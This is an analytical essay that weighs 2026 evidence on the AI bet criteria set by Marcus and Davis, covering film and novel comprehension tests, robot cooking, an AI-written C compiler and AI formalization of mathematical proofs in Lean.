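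They made the film task harder. The AI must now watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, without reading reviews. It has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the film without spoilers or invented events. It must also explain how the characters' conflicts and motivations changed. The novels must be new as well, and the inferences beyond the literal text must be clear to ordinary people. This requirement improves on the 2022 terms because it rules out trick questions and literary theory.

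Brundage cannot win on these everyday tasks alone. Three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. He needs AI to complete eight tasks, so it has to manage at least one of those three. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI acquired all the common sense Davis ever asked for.

The rules for judging are much better than in 2022. The two sides will agree on a panel of judges, who can count a task as done even if no company has tried it, as long as it is feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

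Marcus (2026) wrote on September 2 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was answering Musk's new prediction that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus mentioned that machines still make things up and don't write prize-worthy novels, but he did not go through the ten tasks one by one. Brundage does not appear to have answered in public.

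Marcus had earlier predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, Taylor, an outside assessor, judged him correct but was a little more favourable to AI and thought it could "perhaps" pass the reading task. The trouble with "approximately zero" is that it gives no credit for partial success, and recent tests suggest that AI can do part of both the film and novel tasks.

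### Films

Two tests from 2026 use whole feature films. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 popular sound films, none later than 1963, that are probably out of copyright. Seven of the researchers watched the films in full and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one question, the viewer has to say who first sees Dr. Besant enter the room while Norma is telling Michael how much she loves him. The options include Norma and the audience.

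One drawback of old films is that models have read about them. When Bamman and colleagues gave three leading models only a film's title and year, the models answered about 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed questions until that figure fell to about 25%, which left 628 of the original 779. They then tested several models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best.

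| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.6% |
| 256 still frames, no sound | 39.3% |
| A transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of short clips, made with the sound on | 58.9% |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1% |

People scored 82.0% on a sample of ten films. If anyone who doesn't know an answer guesses at random, a score of *s* percent means they knew (*s* − 25)/75 of the answers. This formula gives 76% for people and 48% for Gemini 3 Flash.

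The comparison with people isn't exact. The human participants were members of the research team answering colleagues' questions. They could go back to the film as often as they liked, and they answered 133 questions from the list before the researchers shortened it. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's smaller models, and the models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI were also small. The researchers used the larger models from all three companies to filter out questions but didn't run the final test on them.

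*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) instead requires written answers to more than 6,300 questions about 94 films released since 2023. An AI model wrote the questions from the screenplays, and most of them are about what the characters know and believe. One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed since Wade recruited him. Early on, Wade promises that a certain agency can repair Logan's ruined world. Half an hour later he admits that he isn't sure, and near the end Logan sees the agency refuse. Someone who remembers only one of these scenes can't give a full answer.

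Another AI model marked each answer against a list of claims. Recall, *R*, is the share of the required claims that the answer makes. Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer's positions on listed claims that are correct. The score for a question is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The best model that was shown the film averaged 0.304 out of 1 and made only 28% of the required claims. It received one frame every five seconds and the subtitles, but no audio.

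These results are poor, but Shaar and colleagues tested only fairly small models with downloadable weights, and they don't report how people would do. Some questions are also doubtful. Two people checked a sample of 150, and both wanted to keep 83%.

A stronger model may be closer to human performance. In *CineMME* (2026), another test of video understanding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.2% on questions about sound, and people scored 75.7%. But the test has separate questions about narrative, so the gap may not be as small for the plot of a whole film.

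The criterion on films is partly met. Models can follow a good deal of a film they have not read about, but the ones that Bamman and colleagues tested are clearly less accurate than people. "Not met" would be too harsh, because results from the strongest models are missing and some of the questions are harder than anything in Marcus's letter, which asks about characters, conflicts and motivations. For example, a viewer can explain what is going on in *His Girl Friday* without remembering where the camera was. The tests do not cover the 2024 requirement to know when to laugh.

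### Novels

In *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, Barnett asked Metaculus users about the novel criterion, and by October 2024 they gave AI a 99% chance of meeting it before 2030. They gave the film criterion the same chance. Few of them expected Marcus to be right about either, but their forecasts are not evidence that any model could do the task.

A fair test needs a novel that isn't discussed in the model's training data, for the same reason that Bamman and colleagues had to throw out questions. The creator of Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a prediction market that uses Marcus's exact words, plans to choose a novel published after the model's training, put the whole text in the prompt and ask questions about it. *Macbeth* would be useless, since the training data probably includes most of what critics have written about it.

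The comments on that market include a joke as a small example of going beyond the literal text. A man walks past a fenced mental hospital every day and hears the patients chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole in the fence, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". The reader has to infer that the patients are counting the people they have poked. An early version of ChatGPT found no particular meaning in the numbers. By early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model explained the joke correctly, but the joke is old and R1 may have learned the explanation from the web.

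A novel requires many such inferences over hundreds of pages. NoCha, a test published in 2024, comes closer to this because models must judge whether statements about recently published novels are true or false. Its original scores are for 2024 models, though, so they can't show what AI could do at the end of 2026.

The best recent evidence comes from the test on films, in which Shaar and colleagues also gave models the screenplay instead of the film. This made it a reading test on a long and fairly new story. The best model averaged 0.544. It made 51% of the required claims and contradicted about 10% of the listed ones, so it left things out much more often than it got them wrong. Omissions would matter less in a conversation, where the person could ask another question.

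This doesn't settle the matter. The screenplays average about 31,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), and a typical novel is several times longer. Screenplays also leave out most of what characters think, while a novelist may describe it at length or hide it behind an unreliable narrator, so it's hard to know whether screenplays or novels are easier.

The criterion on novels is therefore also partly met. Models can answer questions about the beliefs of characters in a long text, and Taylor's "perhaps" at the end of 2025 seems about right. The evidence still lacks a current model's score on complete new novels, alongside the scores of people who have read the same books.

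### Cooking in an arbitrary kitchen

The cooking criterion is the only one that requires a body. Marcus presented it as an extension of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee. He also told Musk that a household robot would need far more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because engineers build roads much the same way from town to town, while every home is different and has its own dangers.

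Marcus never defined a competent cook, but Metaculus did, and Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces the definition. A robot has to cook in at least three kitchens that were not part of its training and prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook. Each dish needs three or more ingredients and some real preparation. The robot may spend up to a week learning where things are. After that it can take at most 1.3 times as long as a professional cook, and no more than 1% of its dishes may fail.

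The last condition is stricter than it looks. One failure in twenty dishes is already a 5% failure rate. Even twenty successes in a row would not show that the robot is good enough, because a robot that ruins 14% of its dishes still has about a 5% chance of doing that. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 dishes without a failure. Most home cooks would not pass that test, so the Metaculus condition is probably stricter than Marcus's word "competent" implies.

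Forecasters were much more doubtful about cooking than about films and novels. In 2025 the 302 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* put the chance of success before 2030 at 26%. Musk's own prediction of August 2026 left out anything that requires "shaping atoms", which would exclude cooking. When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about humanoid robots that autumn, Brooks replied that none in use was even close to 1% as productive as a person. This is an expert's opinion, and a kitchen robot need not be humanoid, but his answer makes it unlikely that a competent robot cook was already at work.

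In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported trials in homes its robots had not seen in training, with chores such as putting dishes in the sink. These trials address the "arbitrary kitchen" half of the criterion better than the "competent cook" half. Unlike a plate being moved to a sink, food changes as it is prepared. Onions burn, sauces thicken, and too much salt can't be undone. A cook also needs to know, for example, what to do with wet flour, which GPT-3 got wrong in 2020.

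Any trial would also have to record how much people helped. If a robot cooks well while someone steers it from another room, the trial shows that its hands are good enough, but not that it can cook on its own.

The cooking criterion is untested. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is not an attempt at it, and neither forecasts nor Brooks's judgement can replace a trial in which a robot has to make dinner there.

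## The bet's criteria on writing software and formalizing proofs

Writing software and formalizing proofs require more expertise than anything else in the 2022 bet, but a computer can check much of the work, for example by compiling a program or running a proof checker. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts without human supervision, which is harder to arrange for cooking.

Marcus predicted that no AI in 2029 could "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" working only from a plain-language specification or conversations with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together would not count.

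### A compiler written by sixteen agents

One of the best-documented large programs written by AI is a C compiler, which turns source code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it. Each copy claimed a task by saving a small text file, which kept the others from starting on it, and then merged its changes into the shared code. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The copies had no internet access and used only the standard library of the programming language Rust.

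The compiler has 100,000 lines, ten times what the bet requires. It can build the Linux operating system for three processor families, as well as several large databases, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler also has known defects. One stage of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC, the established open-source compiler, for that stage. The agents' assembler and linker, which do the final steps of building a program, were still buggy. The compiler fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

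Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the agents to work alone, but he put a lot of effort into finding test suites, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that a failure could be traced to a few files and each agent could work on a different bug.

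A non-expert would not have thought of that. A C compiler is also an unusually convenient project because it has good test suites and a working compiler to compare it with, while a dentist who wants software to run her practice has neither.

According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison also concluded from the review that good software still depends on judgement and clear abstraction. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the defects show the limits of models in early 2026, not necessarily in December.

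### What tests miss and proofs add

Even a compiler that passed every test might have bugs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. So programmers test a tiny sample and hope the rest behave the same way.

A proof can show that a program is correct for all inputs without anyone testing them. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. If it returns *a* when *a* is at least as large as *b*, and *b* when *a* is smaller, it is correct for every pair. Proofs about real programs have thousands of such cases, so people use a proof checker, a small program that verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs for a checker suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they make up nonsense when the checker rejects every invalid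 proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest effort of this kind. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale. Such work used to take experts years. In the process, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

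The guarantees are narrow, though. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, they cover 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Claude proved that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that their output is correct. Because the libraries already existed, the project shows that AI can check programs, not that it can write them without bugs.

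Wrong answers like the calculator's are logic bugs, where software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

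In one project, ten AI agents both wrote a version of the compression library zlib in the language Lean and proved it correct, as the blog kirancodes.me describes. Later testing ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code. The testing did find two bugs, but both were outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

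Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof is only about its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes saying what the program should do. This matters for Marcus's non-expert user. Suppose a hotel owner asks for a system that never books a room twice. Someone has to decide whether a guest who leaves at eleven in the morning clashes with one who arrives that afternoon. The owner won't mention that they don't clash, because it is obvious to her. An AI that gets this wrong can still produce a valid proof that the program follows the wrong rule. So this seemingly technical criterion also depends on the kind of everyday knowledge that Davis has written about for decades.

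### Whether people would pass

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug either. The creator of one prediction market on this criterion, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called "bug-free" silly and untestable and added "reasonably". In July 2025, traders in that market put the chance that AI would succeed at 80%.

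The objection is right. If bugs are scattered independently through a program, and 10,000 lines contain *λ* of them on average, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is e^(−*λ*). A team that leaves one bug per 10,000 lines would produce a bug-free program of that length only 37% of the time. To produce one nine times out of ten, the team could leave only about one bug per 95,000 lines, which I doubt any ordinary team achieves.

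Even well-tested software has bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Firefox is far longer than 10,000 lines, but the count covers only security flaws, which are one kind of bug.

As with films and novels, AI can be fairly compared only with people, so it should pass if it leaves about as few bugs as a competent professional team. Carlini's compiler does not clearly meet even that standard, because he considered its code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's and did not think it could replace a real compiler.

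The software criterion is partly met. AI can write programs much longer than 10,000 lines without relying on existing libraries for the main work. But one compiler, with an expert designing its tests, doesn't show that AI can do this reliably for someone who can't program.

### Formalization on a small example

The last criterion, which Davis framed, requires AI to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer can check.

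*Data Story · AI × Formal Verification* gives a small example, a 1959 olympiad problem that Claude formalized in Lean. The task is to prove that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is irreducible for every natural number *n*. On paper, the proof takes one line. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is 1, so any number that divides both must divide 1. One way to formalize it is as follows.

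1. State the theorem. "Irreducible" becomes "coprime", which Lean's library defines as having a greatest common divisor of 1.
2. Let *d* be a number that divides both 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3. A fact in the library then gives that *d* divides 2(21*n* + 4) and 3(14*n* + 3).
3. Prove that 3(14*n* + 3) = 2(21*n* + 4) + 1. It is safer to write this as a sum than as a subtraction, because in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0.
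4. Use another fact from the library, that a number which divides a sum and one of its two terms also divides the other. So *d* divides 1, and *d* is 1.

Lean checks every step of a proof, but it can't check that the theorem is the one the mathematician meant. If someone carelessly added the assumption that a natural number *n* is less than zero, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no such number exists.

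A research paper is much harder to formalize because it skips steps that experts find obvious and relies on decades of earlier papers, most of which nobody had formalized in 2022. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians checked a difficult proof by Peter Scholze. Scholze proposed the project in December 2020, and a team of well over a dozen people finished it in July 2022, six weeks after Marcus published his prediction.

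### Published proofs in Lean

*Formalization of Erdős problems* describes how, by 2025, a novice could formalize some existing results by going back and forth with a language model. It suggests that this was the best method only very briefly. In June 2026 *Beyond the Library* reported an automated system that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven proofs relied solely on Lean's built-in assumptions.

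In August Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main library, Mathlib. An earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded using a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which.

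According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities during the run but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents did build on earlier human work, including 106 files they adapted from two existing projects.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the price of Claude's output at about $300,000, at Anthropic's public rates. Buzzard compiled the code himself, looked for signs of cheating and found nothing suspicious. The check was sensible, because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, since fixed, let a bogus proof of a few lines pass. Buzzard said the result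 adds nothing to mathematics, since hardly anyone doubted Wiles, but is a big step towards formalizing the modern literature automatically.

Individual mathematicians were soon doing this with their own papers. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists several results that he and his collaborators formalized within two or three weeks. One was his 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, whose formalization took about 36 hours and came to 270,000 lines. In April, he had not expected to be doing this by the end of the year.

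### The test with twenty papers

The "arbitrary proofs" criterion is hard to judge, because a paper may depend on thousands of pages that nobody has formalized. Daniel Litt's discussion with Davis led to a clarification, which Marcus and Brundage attached to their own bet. The proofs must use only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The AI gets 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and must formalize all 20.

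If the papers are independent, a system needs a 96.6% chance of success on each one to have a 50% chance of getting all 20 right. But the rule about libraries removes the biggest obstacle. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether the model could build the definitions and intermediate results that the library lacked.

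Nobody appears to have run the test as Davis and Litt described it. The closest attempt is *Paper2Lean* (2026), whose system produced Lean code that compiled for all 20 papers. But the papers were all about mathematical optimization, and people reviewed and repaired the results afterwards.

There is other strong evidence that AI might pass. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide a basic set of prompts that they say can formalize any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. This is almost exactly the condition Davis and Litt set, though the guide gives no count of failures. By December Google DeepMind had used AI to formalize thousands of papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*.

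*AIProver* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It cites a test called ArXivLean, in which no model could prove more than 20% of theorems from recent research. That result is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's experience, but part of the explanation may be that he chose the papers and could keep the agents running for days.

A more basic problem is whether the formal theorems match the papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to verify this for its collection. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in 2026, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). If a system made this mistake independently on 13% of papers, it would have only about a 6% chance of formalizing 20 papers without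 making it. Judges would therefore have to read all 20 statements as well as run the checker.

They would also need a rule for papers with flawed proofs. The system in *Beyond the Library* found a gap in a published proof, and a faithful translation of a proof with a gap will not pass a checker. It would be unreasonable to count that failure against the AI.

The proof criterion is partly met, and is closer to being met than any of the other four. AI has formalized far harder proofs than Davis and Litt required. The missing evidence is a varied sample of papers that the developers didn't choose, with a count of the failures. I expect a current system, given several days per paper, would do very well on such a sample, but the criterion requires 20 out of 20, so a single misread definition would mean failure.

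### New theorems

Formalizing a known proof is different from finding a new one, and in 2026 AI did both. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity (2026) commented that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more, since AI can generate it. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of spaces.

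In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Novaknown reports that the proof took about six weeks and is 17.4 million lines of Lean. The theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, so it is unlikely to state the wrong thing. Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, said that nobody understands the proof but that he has never been more confident in one.

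None of these results counts towards the bet's criterion, which is about converting proofs from the existing literature. They are much more impressive than anything the criterion requires, and they are relevant to what Davis wrote about AI and mathematics in 2025.

### Davis on AI mathematics

Davis commented on the subject four times that year, three of them in articles with Marcus that he lists among his writings for a general audience. In February they called AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, an "impressive accomplishment, but still a long path ahead". Their April article was titled "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". In May Davis wrote comments on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. The comments are unpublished, but he lists them in *Surveys and commentary* on his website. In July, after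 systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he and Marcus asked, "What does it all mean?"

The April title may have been a fair description of the models available that month, but it soon became inaccurate. The gold medals came three months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 19 months later. "A long path ahead" was also a poor guide to how long the path would take.

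Davis was not unusual in this. Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), called the olympiad results immensely impressive but said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. His argument was sensible, but the hypothesis was resolved the following year.

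In March 2025, Litt bet at three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own, at a comparable cost, that were as good as the best few of 2025. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

Neither of Davis's lists includes a similar reassessment, but both date from the first half of 2026, before Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the new theorems appeared that autumn.
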